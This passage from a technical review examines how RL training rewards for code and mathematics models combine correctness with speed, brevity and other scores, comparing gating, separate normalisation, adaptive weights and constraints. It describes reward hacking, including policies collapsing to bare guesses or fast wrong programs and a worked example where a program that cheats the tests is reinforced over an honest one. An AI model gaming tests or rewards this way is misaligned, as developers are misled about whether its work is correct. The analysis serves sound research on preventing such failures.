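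The proof follows that of the failure theorem with the two actions swapped, so the primary action's probability now approaches 1. A response that earns only the auxiliary score gets 0, the lowest reward in the model, so its advantage is never positive. The result holds for any starting policy and any positive $\lambda$, as long as serious attempts sometimes succeed ($\rho > 0$) and the two scores aren't always earned together ($\eta < 1$). Convergence can still be very slow. One calculation with $\eta = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.1$ needed 1.2 million updates.

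In the model, both actions have the same chance of earning both scores, which leaves out a trade-off between correctness and speed that a developer would care about. With $\lambda = 1$, a third action that always produced fast programs, 55% of them correct, would earn 0.55. That is more than the primary action's 0.505, although the primary action is correct 91% of the time. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the primary action's reward to about 0.84, above the third action's. The theorem holds for any positive $\lambda$, but the choice of $\lambda$ still matters for policies outside the model.

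### Results on code

The code experiments used the competition-style problems and speed limits from the previous section. With the 60-millisecond limit, the three rewards gave these results. Running time is the average over programs that ran without timing out, and the last column for each model gives the share of programs that were correct and faster than the human solution:

| Training reward | 1.7B: solved | 1.7B: time | 1.7B: fast and correct | 4B: solved | 4B: time | 4B: fast and correct |
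|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 32.5% | 359 ms | 10.3% | 59.3% | 486 ms | 16.4% |
| Tests and speed, plain sum | 9.6% | 12 ms | 4.3% | 35.0% | 63 ms | 20.1% |
| TAG | 35.5% | 307 ms | 9.9% | 59.5% | 434 ms | 21.5% |

The gate prevented the collapse in both models. It also removed the perverse incentive that came from how the test harness measured speed. With the gate, fixing a bug in a slow program raises its reward from 0 to 0.5, while under the plain sum the reward could stay the same.

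The evidence that the speed score helped is weaker. When trained with it, the larger model wrote more programs that were both fast and correct than when trained on tests alone, but the smaller model wrote slightly fewer.

Results with the 3-millisecond limit give a rough idea of the noise. No correct program could meet the limit, so TAG's reward was always 0 or 0.5, which GRPO normalises to the same advantages as 0 or 1. TAG was therefore equivalent to training on tests alone, yet the share of problems solved differed between the two by 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one. The smaller model's 3-point gain in the table could also be noise.

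### Results on mathematics

On mathematics, Li and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the smaller of the two scores. When both scores are 0 or 1, this is the same as their product. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, and the average response length in the brevity runs:

| Training reward | 1.7B: solved, brevity | 1.7B: tokens | 1.7B: solved, negative answers | 4B: solved, brevity | 4B: tokens | 4B: solved, negative answers |
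|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 328 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 310 | 63.4 |
| Smaller of the two scores | 14.2 | 9 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 9 | 5.1 |
| TAG | 45.3 | 220 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 175 | 63.2 |

The minimum never rewards a response for the auxiliary score alone, but it still collapsed in three of the four settings because it doesn't reward correctness alone either. A correct solution over 200 tokens received the same reward as a wrong one, and fewer than 1% of the untrained models' responses were both correct and under 200 tokens. Bare guesses were short and sometimes correct, so they were sometimes rewarded. In the negative-answer setting, only about 5% of the problems offered any reward, and the larger model learned to answer most problems with a negative number. The half credit that TAG gives for correctness alone is therefore an important part of the method.

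With its brevity bonus, TAG shortened the responses by 33% and 44%, but the models' solve rates were 2.8 and 5.3 points lower than after training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues estimate the noise at about 2 points, so the loss for the larger model is probably real. One would expect such a drop if a short correct answer earns twice the reward of a long one.

The method also worked when the reward combined correctness, brevity and negative answers. The smaller model kept 82% of the accuracy it reached with correctness-only training, and the larger model kept 90%. With a plain sum of the scores, the models kept 4% to 5%.

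### How the election could go wrong

Choosing the wrong anchor is worse than using no gate. If speed were the anchor in the example with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the auxiliary action would earn 0.55 and the primary action 0.1, a gap of 0.45 compared with 0.045 under the plain average.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. In their three-action model, the election picks whichever behaviour was more common in the starting policy. On a hard task with a popular shortcut, that would be the shortcut. The 3-millisecond limit seems to be such a case, since 64% of the smaller model's programs already met it before training. The speed probe still drifted 16 times as far as the correctness probe, perhaps because the policy settled on one kind of trivial program instead of keeping its original mix.

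A score that hardly varies is a more serious problem, because most groups then produce no update and the policy barely drifts. A score for compiling could therefore be selected if the starting model's programs nearly always compile, as could a test score from a broken harness that fails every program. The experiments don't test this case, because their auxiliary scores were for brevity, negative answers and speed.

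The probes are probably unnecessary for most code training, because the developer already knows that correctness should come first. They might help when several learned scores conflict and none is obviously the most important, but Li and colleagues assume that one score should take priority and leave other cases to future work.

### When the gate opens for a cheat

A program that passes the tests by cheating also has its secondary scores counted. Such programs are often short and fast, so they may earn higher secondary scores than genuine solutions do.

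If a group contains an honest program that is correct but slow, a cheating program that passes instantly, and two programs that fail, tests alone give the honest and cheating programs the same advantage of +1. Under TAG with $\lambda = 1$, their rewards are 0.5 and 1, and their advantages are +0.30 and +1.51. The speed bonus therefore makes training reinforce the cheating program much more strongly than the honest one. This example is calculated from the formula, and the experiments didn't test for such cheating.

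Test results are also weak evidence of how good the reasoning is. When Fan and colleagues checked solutions by hand, they found some that passed despite flawed reasoning, and some with good reasoning that failed over a detail such as a missing import. Under the gate, solutions of the second kind get no reasoning score.

### When no program passes

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 17.6% of the code evaluation problems within four attempts. About 82% of groups of four would therefore have contained no passing program, and under TAG those groups provide no training signal.

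Not every score should be counted only when the tests pass. This rule makes sense for speed, style and security, which are worth having in a correct program. A score for similarity to a reference solution is most useful when no program passes, and the rule removes it in those cases. The score then only rewards correct programs for looking like the reference, which penalises correct alternatives.

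Training can keep a signal when the tests fail if the unreliable score counts only after a pass, while a separate graded reward for test results always counts. Fan and colleagues tried this with the same four reward levels as CodeRL. After 400 steps, the model solved 24.1% of LiveCodeBench problems with the graded test reward alone, 25.3% with the gated reasoning reward, and 27.1% with both. The percentages fit a set of 166 problems, so these are 40, 42 and 45 solved problems, too close for a firm ranking. A graded test reward also brings back the small reward for turning a crash into a wrong answer.

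Gan and colleagues instead trained the model on some failures without rewarding them. If a test exposed the bug but gave the wrong output, they ran a reference solution to get the correct output. They showed this to the model, recorded how it changed the model's token probabilities, and trained the model to produce similar probabilities without seeing the correct output. Only about 8% to 12% of the responses went through this process, but adding it to plain GRPO raised joint success from 25.17% to 28.38%. The method requires a trusted solution and a failed response that is partly right.

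### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. The method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state $s$. For code, a state could be the part of the program written so far, and its potential could be its similarity to the reference. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

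$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel when the extra rewards are added up, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If every finished program has a potential of 0, this total is the same for every program written for a given prompt, so it can't affect which one is best.

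Suppose the near-copy's potential is 0 at the start, 1.0 halfway through and 1.9 just before the program ends. The extra rewards are then +1.0, +0.9 and, at the end, −1.9. They add up to 0, so the near-copy's total reward is the −0.3 from its failed test. The correct program might receive extra rewards of +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4, which also add up to 0 and leave its total at +1. The extra rewards give the policy early guidance without changing either program's total.

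Nothing later cancels PPOCoder's match scores. The near-copy keeps its 1.9 points and the correct program its 0.4, so the bonus can change which program scores highest. Masud and colleagues call these match scores shaping, as is common, but the guarantee applies only to rewards of the form above. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other extra reward that depends on the transition changes the best policy in some tasks.

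The shaping rewards have no effect in GRPO, which uses only each program's total reward. They add the same amount to every total in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes them. Only an algorithm that uses rewards at individual tokens, such as PPO with a value function, can benefit from receiving them early. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, not that training will find it. If the best policy under the original reward is to cheat on the tests, cheating remains the best policy after shaping.

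### What the 2026 survey recommends

Masud and colleagues advise against weighted sums in which a high proxy score can make up for failed execution. They recommend keeping the test result primary and using it to gate, calibrate or filter the other scores. They also ask researchers to report how sensitive the results are to the weights, to check whether each proxy ranks programs in the same order as the tests, and to watch for cases where the combined reward rises but accuracy doesn't.

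Few of the papers in the survey follow this advice on combining scores. The survey describes fixed weighted sums as common. It calls rules that adjust one score's weight according to another nascent, and its example is ReCode, under that system's earlier name. It describes constraints on correctness as mostly implicit, as in AceCoder, which uses test results to select its training pairs. It found no method that looks for Pareto-optimal trade-offs, in which no score can improve without another getting worse. The survey gives no counts for these labels, and it covers papers only up to December 2025, so it misses the 2026 experiments on TAG and test generation.

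They favour a correctness filter or constraint for writing programs from descriptions, translating code and repairing bugs. For code completion and vulnerability repair, which often lack the trustworthy tests that a gate relies on, they recommend putting the scores on a common scale before adding them.

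## Changing the weights or the scale of the scores

Giving the auxiliary scores a small weight is the simplest alternative to a gate. How small the weight must be depends on whether it only has to rank finished programs correctly or also has to keep the model from learning a shortcut.

### When a fixed weight is small enough

For finished programs, the gain from passing must exceed everything the auxiliary scores can add. If passing raises the primary score by $\Delta$ and the auxiliary scores together can vary by $S_{max}$, every correct program outranks every failing one when

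$$w_A\, S_{max} < w_P\, \Delta$$

In PPOCoder's reward, passing every test instead of failing one is worth 1.3 points and the match scores can vary by 2, so any weight on them below 0.65 is enough. At 0.6, the near-copy that fails a test gets −0.3 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 0.84, and the correct program gets 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.24. (The limit of 0.15 in the previous section was stricter because it also kept failed tests, crashes and compile errors in order.)

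Training needs a stricter condition, because a policy can only attempt a correct program, and the attempt succeeds with some probability $\rho$. Suppose a serious attempt earns $w_P$ when it succeeds, while a shortcut always earns $w_A$ and never passes. The shortcut has the higher average reward whenever

$$w_A > \rho\, w_P$$

With weights of 1 and 0.4, every correct program scores higher than every shortcut. But if only 30% of serious attempts succeed, they average 0.3, which is less than the shortcut's average of 0.4. The break-even point is the same in the model Li and colleagues used for their failure theorem, because both kinds of program in that model have the same chance of earning both scores.

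The same reasoning tightens the limit for PPOCoder. Suppose padding raises the match scores by 0.5 in total but breaks every program that would have worked. If 10% of programs work without padding, breaking them loses an average of 0.13 points, so the weight on the match scores must be below 0.26 for padding to lower the total reward.

### How GRPO moves the threshold

Dr. GRPO follows this average-reward rule in the simplified model, but ordinary GRPO doesn't, because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues calculated the effect for groups of eight in which no program can earn both scores. These are numerical results for particular starting policies, and no theorem covers them. The table shows the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, at which serious attempts still take over:

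| Success rate of serious attempts | Average-reward rule | GRPO, starting with 85% serious attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | none found | none found |

("None found" means that the shortcut won even at a ratio of 0.001, the smallest that Li and colleagues tried.)

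When serious attempts usually succeed, GRPO allows a larger auxiliary weight than the average-reward rule does. For example, if three correct programs in a group of four receive a reward of 1 each and a fast wrong one receives 0.9, the wrong program's advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had received 0. A small difference in reward is therefore enough to discourage the wrong program strongly.

When serious attempts rarely succeed, the same division works against correctness. If a group contains no correct program, a fast wrong program gets the full advantage however small $w_A$ is, as happened with a tiny formatting reward in the first GRPO examples. Such groups are common on hard problems. If half of the rollouts are serious attempts and 20% of those succeed, about 43% of groups of eight contain no correct program.

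A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so under GRPO no single weight is safe for all of them. However, the calculation treats each prompt separately, while a real model shares its parameters across prompts. The model could therefore apply a shortcut learned on hard problems to easy ones, or carry over a habit of solving easy problems to hard ones.

### A weight that worked for only one model

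Li and colleagues tested a weight of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary score, on mathematics but not on code. With a bonus for negative answers, Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of its accuracy, but Qwen3-1.7B collapsed. With a bonus for answers under 200 tokens, both models collapsed. They also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model with the negative-answer bonus. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but accuracy still ended at 2% to 3%.

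The collapsed policies weren't even good at earning the reward they were trained on. The last two columns are calculated from the held-out scores. They compare each policy's average reward under the 0.9/0.1 weights with what the policy trained on correctness alone would have earned under the same weights:

| Model and bonus | Accuracy, weighted sum | Accuracy, correctness only | Reward, weighted sum | Reward, correctness only |
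|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 15.5% | 31.0% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 4B, brevity | 20.0% | 50.3% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 2.7% | 31.0% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 4B, negative answers | 49.2% | 50.3% | 0.45 | 0.46 |

In all three collapses, the more accurate policy would have earned a higher weighted score, but training still ended at the worse one. The low initial success rates may explain why. With these weights, a serious attempt that earns no bonus must succeed more than 11% of the time to beat a guaranteed bonus of 0.1. Before training, the smaller model answered 6.8% of problems correctly and the larger one 4.8%. The shortcut was therefore the better choice at first, and a policy that settles on it stops making the serious attempts it could learn from.

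The larger model presumably escaped in one setting because it learned to solve problems before negative answers became common. Only 0.5% of its answers were negative at the start. If this explanation is right, adding the auxiliary score only after the success rate passes the break-even point should help, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Rubric Dropout, which leaves the auxiliary score out of a random half of the groups, produced the same pattern as the 0.9/0.1 weights. The Qwen3-4B run with the negative-answer bonus did not collapse, but the other three runs did.

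Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that moderate changes to a weight may do little. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one score for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a competition benchmark, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. When the length score was gated, so that it counted only for correct answers, lowering its weight relaxed the limit steadily. Changing a weight therefore seems to work better for adjusting a gated score than as a substitute for gating.

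### Normalising each score separately

A weight also means little unless the scores vary by similar amounts. If the test score varies widely within a group and the style score hardly varies, equal weights give the test score most of the influence. Liu and colleagues remove this difference by normalising each score within the group before adding them. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), has two steps. The first computes

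$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is rollout $i$'s score on component $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover that component's scores within the group. The second step normalises these totals across all the prompts in the training batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues introduced separately, uses an equally weighted version of the first step. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, there is no second step.

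Suppose a group contains one correct but slow program, two fast wrong ones, and one that is neither correct nor fast. The test scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, which give the correct program +1.73, as before. The speed scores are 0, 1, 1, 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which give it −1:

| Program | Tests | Speed | GRPO on the sum | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, slow | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
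| Wrong, fast (two programs) | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, slow | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO treats the correct program and the fast wrong ones alike because their total scores are equal. Separate normalisation ranks the correct program higher, but only because fewer programs passed than were fast. If two programs were correct but slow and one was fast but wrong, the wrong program would get +0.73 and each correct one +0.42, while GRPO would still give all three +0.58. Separate normalisation favours whichever score is rarer, and as a policy improves, that may well be speed.

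A smaller weight can correct this. With a speed weight of 0.5 in the second group, each correct program gets +0.71 and the fast, incorrect one gets −0.13, before the batch step. Weights also keep more of their effect here than in ordinary GRPO. In a group with no correct programs and one fast one, a speed weight of 0.1 gives the fast program an advantage of 0.17, instead of the 1.73 it would get in ordinary GRPO. The batch step would magnify this advantage again only if most of the batch also had no correct programs.

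Liu and colleagues defend their method differently, arguing that GRPO discards information. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no scores, GRPO gives the better program +0.71 whether it beats the other on one score or on both. (They divide by one less than the number of rollouts when computing the variance.) Normalising each score separately gives that program +0.71 in the first case and +1.41 in the second, so satisfying both goals produces a stronger update.

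One of Liu and colleagues' examples is wrong, however. In a group of three, two rollouts earn only the first score and the third earns only the second, so all the totals are equal and GRPO makes no update. Normalising each score separately gives non-zero values, but the two sets of values are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. The resulting advantages are therefore zero, although Liu and colleagues say they are not. Unless the weights differ, neither method produces an update from a group that consists only of slow correct programs and fast wrong ones.

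### GDPO's results on code

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on a set of 24,000 coding problems, using either two or three scores. The first was the fraction of tests passed. The second was 1 if the response stayed within the length limit and the program passed every test, so it already had a gate. The third, used only in some runs, was 1 if the program ran without a compile or runtime error. These are averages over four sets of evaluation problems, calculated from the separate results:

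| Training | Tests passed | Responses over the length limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| Two scores, GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two scores, GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three scores, GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three scores, GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two scores, GDPO passed more tests on all four sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With three scores, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, and GDPO had fewer over-long responses and slightly fewer errors. Liu and colleagues give one figure per condition for code, without the repeated runs they used for another task, so the smaller differences could be noise. They also measure the share of tests passed, which gives partial credit to programs that don't solve the problem.

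The error score is somewhat suspect because it has no gate. With GDPO, adding it cut the share of programs with errors from 19.6% to 12.8%, but the share of tests passed fell slightly, from 63.4% to 62.0%. Some of the programs that stopped crashing may have started giving wrong answers instead, which could happen if they used a catch-all exception handler. Liu and colleagues don't report what those programs looked like.

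The evidence for GDPO is stronger on other tasks. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools with the right names and arguments, running each method five times. GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1, a mismatch that separate normalisation should help with. The model never learned the format when trained with a version of GRPO that left out the division by the standard deviation.

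Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length lowered its accuracy from 55.9% to 37.5%. When Yuan and colleagues kept the same weights but used GDPO, which normalises each score separately, accuracy fell only to 52.5%.

### Where separate normalisation failed

MO-GRPO, which normalises each score separately, did little to stop the collapse on code that Li and colleagues observed with a plain sum. In their speed experiments, both Qwen models trained with it solved fewer problems than before training. The mathematics results were just as bad: with the negative-answer bonus, the two models solved 3.3% and 2.1% of problems within four attempts.

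Li and colleagues' failure theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because two programs with the same total can get different advantages, so they calculated what would happen in the simplified model. When serious attempts succeed 90% of the time, MO-GRPO moves to the shortcut if less than about 18% of programs earn both scores. Above that level, the outcome depends on the starting policy. When serious attempts succeed 75% of the time or less, even a policy that begins with almost only serious attempts drifts towards the shortcut at every level of overlap they checked, up to 60%. This happens because, as in the second group of the four-rollout example, a fast wrong program gets a large bonus for being unusual when almost every program is slow.

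Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO itself. GDPO's batch step rescales all the advantages together and doesn't change their order within a group, so it probably wouldn't have prevented these collapses. The difference between their results and the coding results for GDPO more likely comes from the scores they used. Liu and colleagues rewarded short responses only when the program passed every test, while Li and colleagues gave wrong programs full credit for speed.

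Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes four failed attempts at separate normalisation on a search agent, a model that answers questions by looking up documents. The reward had five parts: word overlap with the correct answer, use of evidence, cost, redundant searches and a penalty on actions. None of the four versions beat an earlier system that added the scores after gating them on correctness:

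- The first normalised all five scores and failed.
- The second used scores for search strategy and became unstable.
- The third gated those strategy scores and ran out of memory at about step 213, without having learned anything.
- The fourth rewarded actions by their marginal usefulness within a budget and had learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma says his method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, is different from the similarly named method from Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, although both begin by normalising each score within the group. He blames the failures on correlated scores, since an agent that searches more tends to find better evidence but also costs more. Scores that rise together would reinforce each other when added, so correlation alone can't explain the failures. The conflict between accuracy and cost is a better explanation, and so is his other diagnosis, that normalisation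 diluted the accuracy signal. If accuracy varies a lot and the other four scores vary very little, a plain sum mostly follows accuracy. Normalising all five gives accuracy only a fifth of the total weight.

This report is a useful warning but weak evidence against GDPO. The four versions differed in more than their normalisation, one of them failed because it ran out of memory, and Verma has no measured best result for the first two. The task was also search rather than code. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes another search system, which is trained with NVIDIA's GDPO.

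In Verma's failed runs, the number of search steps per question jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell, so a jump may be an early warning. He suggests saving the model and intervening when that number exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, a multiplier he describes as a rule of thumb. A developer training a model on code could watch program length or running time in the same way.

### Weights that change during training

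A fixed weight can't respond when one score reaches its maximum and another falls behind. Yuan and colleagues' Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) recalculates the weights as training proceeds. It keeps a moving average of each score's mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$, and turns them into three signals:

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \quad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \quad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p\, \Delta_i)$$

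Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, $\Delta_i$ is the latest change in $\mu_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The shortfall signal $S_i$ is therefore high when a score lags behind the others. The volatility signal $V_i$ is high when a score varies a lot relative to its mean, and the progress signal $P_i$ is high when the score has stalled or is falling. AMRP multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

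Suppose 25% of answers are correct, 90% have the right format and 90% are short enough, and none of these shares is changing. If all three are yes-or-no scores and the settings are the defaults ($k_s = k_p = 5$, $\lambda = 1$), correctness gets a weight of 2.67 and the other two get 0.17 each. A wrong answer that meets the format and length rules earns 0.33, while a correct answer that breaks both earns 2.67. With a weight of 1 on each score, they would earn 2 and 1.

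Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with equal weights and with two versions of an earlier method, DRBO, each of which adjusts the weights using a single signal. One raises the weight of low scores, and the other raises the weight of scores that have recently improved. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct under GRPO, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
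|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |

AMRP was the only method that left the model more accurate than before training, but it scored about 25 points lower than equal weights on both format and length. On the hardest benchmark, AIME, only 43% of its responses had the right format, largely because long solutions reached the token limit before closing their tags. This trade-off is good if correctness matters most, but it might not be for a developer whose software can't read badly formatted answers. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model, accuracy rose from 15.87% to 18.60% with almost no loss on the other two scores.

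It is unclear how much of this gain comes from changing the weights during training and how much from giving correctness more weight. Yuan and colleagues tried one fixed alternative, with 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, and accuracy reached 45.92%. But those weights fail the first condition in this section, because a wrong answer that meets both the format and length rules earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer that meets neither. They didn't try a fixed weight large enough to keep correct answers ahead, so AMRP has not yet been compared with a well-chosen fixed weight.

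AMRP also raised accuracy with other training algorithms, from 52.54% to 57.24% with GDPO and from 54.34% to 57.79% with PPO. AMRP with GDPO was less accurate than AMRP with ordinary GRPO, although Yuan and colleagues describe AMRP and GDPO as complementary.

The evidence for each of the three signals is weaker. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points. A drop that large is surprising for the progress signal, which changes a score's weight by less than 4% when the score's moving average rises by 0.01 in a step. The signal could matter during the few steps when the format and length scores rise sharply, but the drop might also reflect ordinary variation between runs. Accuracy ranged from 54.45% to 60.72% across all the settings tested, and was highest with the defaults. The worst setting still easily beat equal weights, although it left the model slightly less accurate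 than before training.

AMRP has not been tested on code, where a lagging score may not be the one that matters. Suppose a policy passes the tests 60% of the time but meets a speed requirement only 10% of the time. With the default settings and no recent change in either score, speed gets a weight of 1.86 and correctness gets 0.14. A wrong program that exits at once would get about 13 times the reward of a slow correct one. The developer can multiply the calculated weights by fixed preferences, but correctness would need a preference of about 13 to 1 to have the same weight as speed.

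## Constraints, caps and distance penalties

Adaptive weights such as AMRP's change according to which score is lagging, but they set no level at which a score is good enough. Constraints, caps and distance penalties do set limits. A constraint holds a score at a chosen level, a cap gives no further reward above that level, and a distance penalty restricts how far the policy moves from its starting model.

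### Finding the level past which a score stops helping

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this level the score's proxy point. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model of people's preferences usually supplies the reward.) To find it, they train a policy on one score alone, without a KL penalty, and regularly measure quality with a separate metric. Quality rises and then falls, and the proxy point is the score when quality peaks.

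Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched a reference reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other measured whether a classifier gave the line and the reference reply the same intent, such as asking a question. To measure quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety instead of asking people.

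A level that is safe for one score alone may be too high when two scores are trained together. Take PPOCoder's two match scores, which both rise when the policy imitates the reference more closely. Suppose training raises them by $x$ and $y$, in arbitrary units, and quality changes by

$$(x + y) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y)^2$$

Quality peaks at $x = 1$ if only $x$ rises, and at $y = 1$ if only $y$ rises. But holding both at 1 changes quality by 2 − 2 = 0. Quality is highest when $x + y = 1$, for example at 0.5 each.

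Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores and used its highest point as the joint target. This point differed from the proxy points found for each score separately.

### A weight that adjusts itself

In their most successful version, training looks for the policy closest to the starting model whose average scores $v_i$ equal their targets $\theta_i$. Each score gets a Lagrange multiplier $\xi_i$, a weight that changes during training:

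$$\max_\pi \min_\xi \; -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \sum_i \xi_i (v_i - \theta_i)$$

The algorithm updates the policy with the current multipliers, then updates each multiplier with step size $\alpha$:

$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \alpha(\theta_i - v_i)$$

A score's weight rises when the score is below its target and falls when it is above. Suppose a similarity score averages 0.7, its target is 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Each update lowers the multiplier by 0.1, so a multiplier that starts at 0.2 reaches zero after two updates and −0.1 after three. Once the multiplier is negative, the policy earns reward for being less similar to the reference, which pushes the score back towards 0.5.

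Noisy scores can make the multipliers swing too far, so Moskovitz and colleagues pass each one through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. With $N$ scores, the advantage used for the policy update is

$$A = \Big(N - \sum_i \tanh \xi_i\Big) A_{KL} + \sum_i \tanh(\xi_i)\, A_i$$

where $A_{KL}$ is the advantage for staying close to the starting model. When the scores need less weight, the pull towards the starting model gets stronger.

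Some rewards described as Lagrangian have fixed multipliers. One example is in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about changing the facts a language model uses in its answers. That reward is a weighted sum with penalties, so nothing enforces the constraint.

### The dialogue experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways of using the targets:

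| Version | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Maximise the weighted sum, with a KL penalty | Worse than the floor and exact-target versions |
| Ceiling | Maximise the weighted sum, with no score above its target | Also worse, apparently because training was unstable |
| Floor | Stay close to the starting model, with every score at least at its target | Better, though the intent score drifted past its target |
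| Exact target | Stay close to the starting model, with every score at its target | Slightly better still by the end |

The comparison was reasonably fair because the fixed weights were the best found in ten trial runs, and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. Each version ran with five random seeds. When training lasted three times as long, the exact-target version was also more stable than fixed weights.

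The targets had to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made quality rise sooner but level off lower, and raising them by 10% led to over-optimisation. The joint targets also worked better than the two separate proxy points. To avoid the trial runs, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for targets during a single, longer run. This worked well, but they caution that the range of plausible targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

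These methods all require some access to the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which applies the method to a single learned reward model, relies on a trusted "gold" model to find the proxy point. For code, hidden tests could serve this purpose with little effort, although the developer would need a separate set of tests to evaluate the final policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) object that constrained training only replaces the problem of designing a reward with the problem of choosing constraints and weights.

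### A constraint that did not protect correctness

Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method only on dialogue. Li and colleagues adapted it for their experiments with two yes-or-no scores, but used it only in the mathematics experiments, not the code ones.

It failed almost as badly as a plain sum of the rewards. With the brevity bonus, Qwen3-1.7B solved 14.0% of problems within four attempts and Qwen3-4B solved 22.2%. With the negative-answer bonus, they solved 3.5% and 4.0%. All four results are within one percentage point of the plain sum's results and far below those from training on correctness alone. Two Llama models did better with the brevity bonus, staying above 60% accuracy on a single attempt, but fell to 8.1% and 6.6% with the negative-answer bonus.

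These results say little about holding a score at its proxy point, because Li and colleagues set a floor for the auxiliary score and no ceiling. Their reward was $R_P + \nu R_A$, where $R_P$ is correctness, $R_A$ is the auxiliary score and $\nu$ is the multiplier. It started at 0.5 and changed after every batch by

$$0.05 \times (0.5 - \text{average of } R_A)$$

At first almost no answers were short, so $\nu$ rose by about 0.025 per batch and pushed the policy harder towards brevity. Once more than half were short, $\nu$ fell, reaching zero within about twenty steps. From then on, the policy trained on correctness alone. But the Qwen models had already learned to write bare guesses, and they never recovered.

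The brevity floor was compatible with much better accuracy, which both models maintained under TAG even though 55% of the smaller model's answers and 71% of the larger model's were short. The constraint applied only to the share of short answers, so bare guesses satisfied it as well as concise solutions did. The floor for negative answers was itself a bad target. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative, so a policy that answered half the problems with negative numbers could be at most about 55% accurate.

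GRPO also makes a gradually fading multiplier less effective. In groups with no correct answers, the auxiliary score keeps its full influence until $\nu$ reaches exactly zero, just as it does with a small fixed weight. Moskovitz and colleagues avoid this by applying the multipliers to separate advantages.

### Caps and the log-sigmoid

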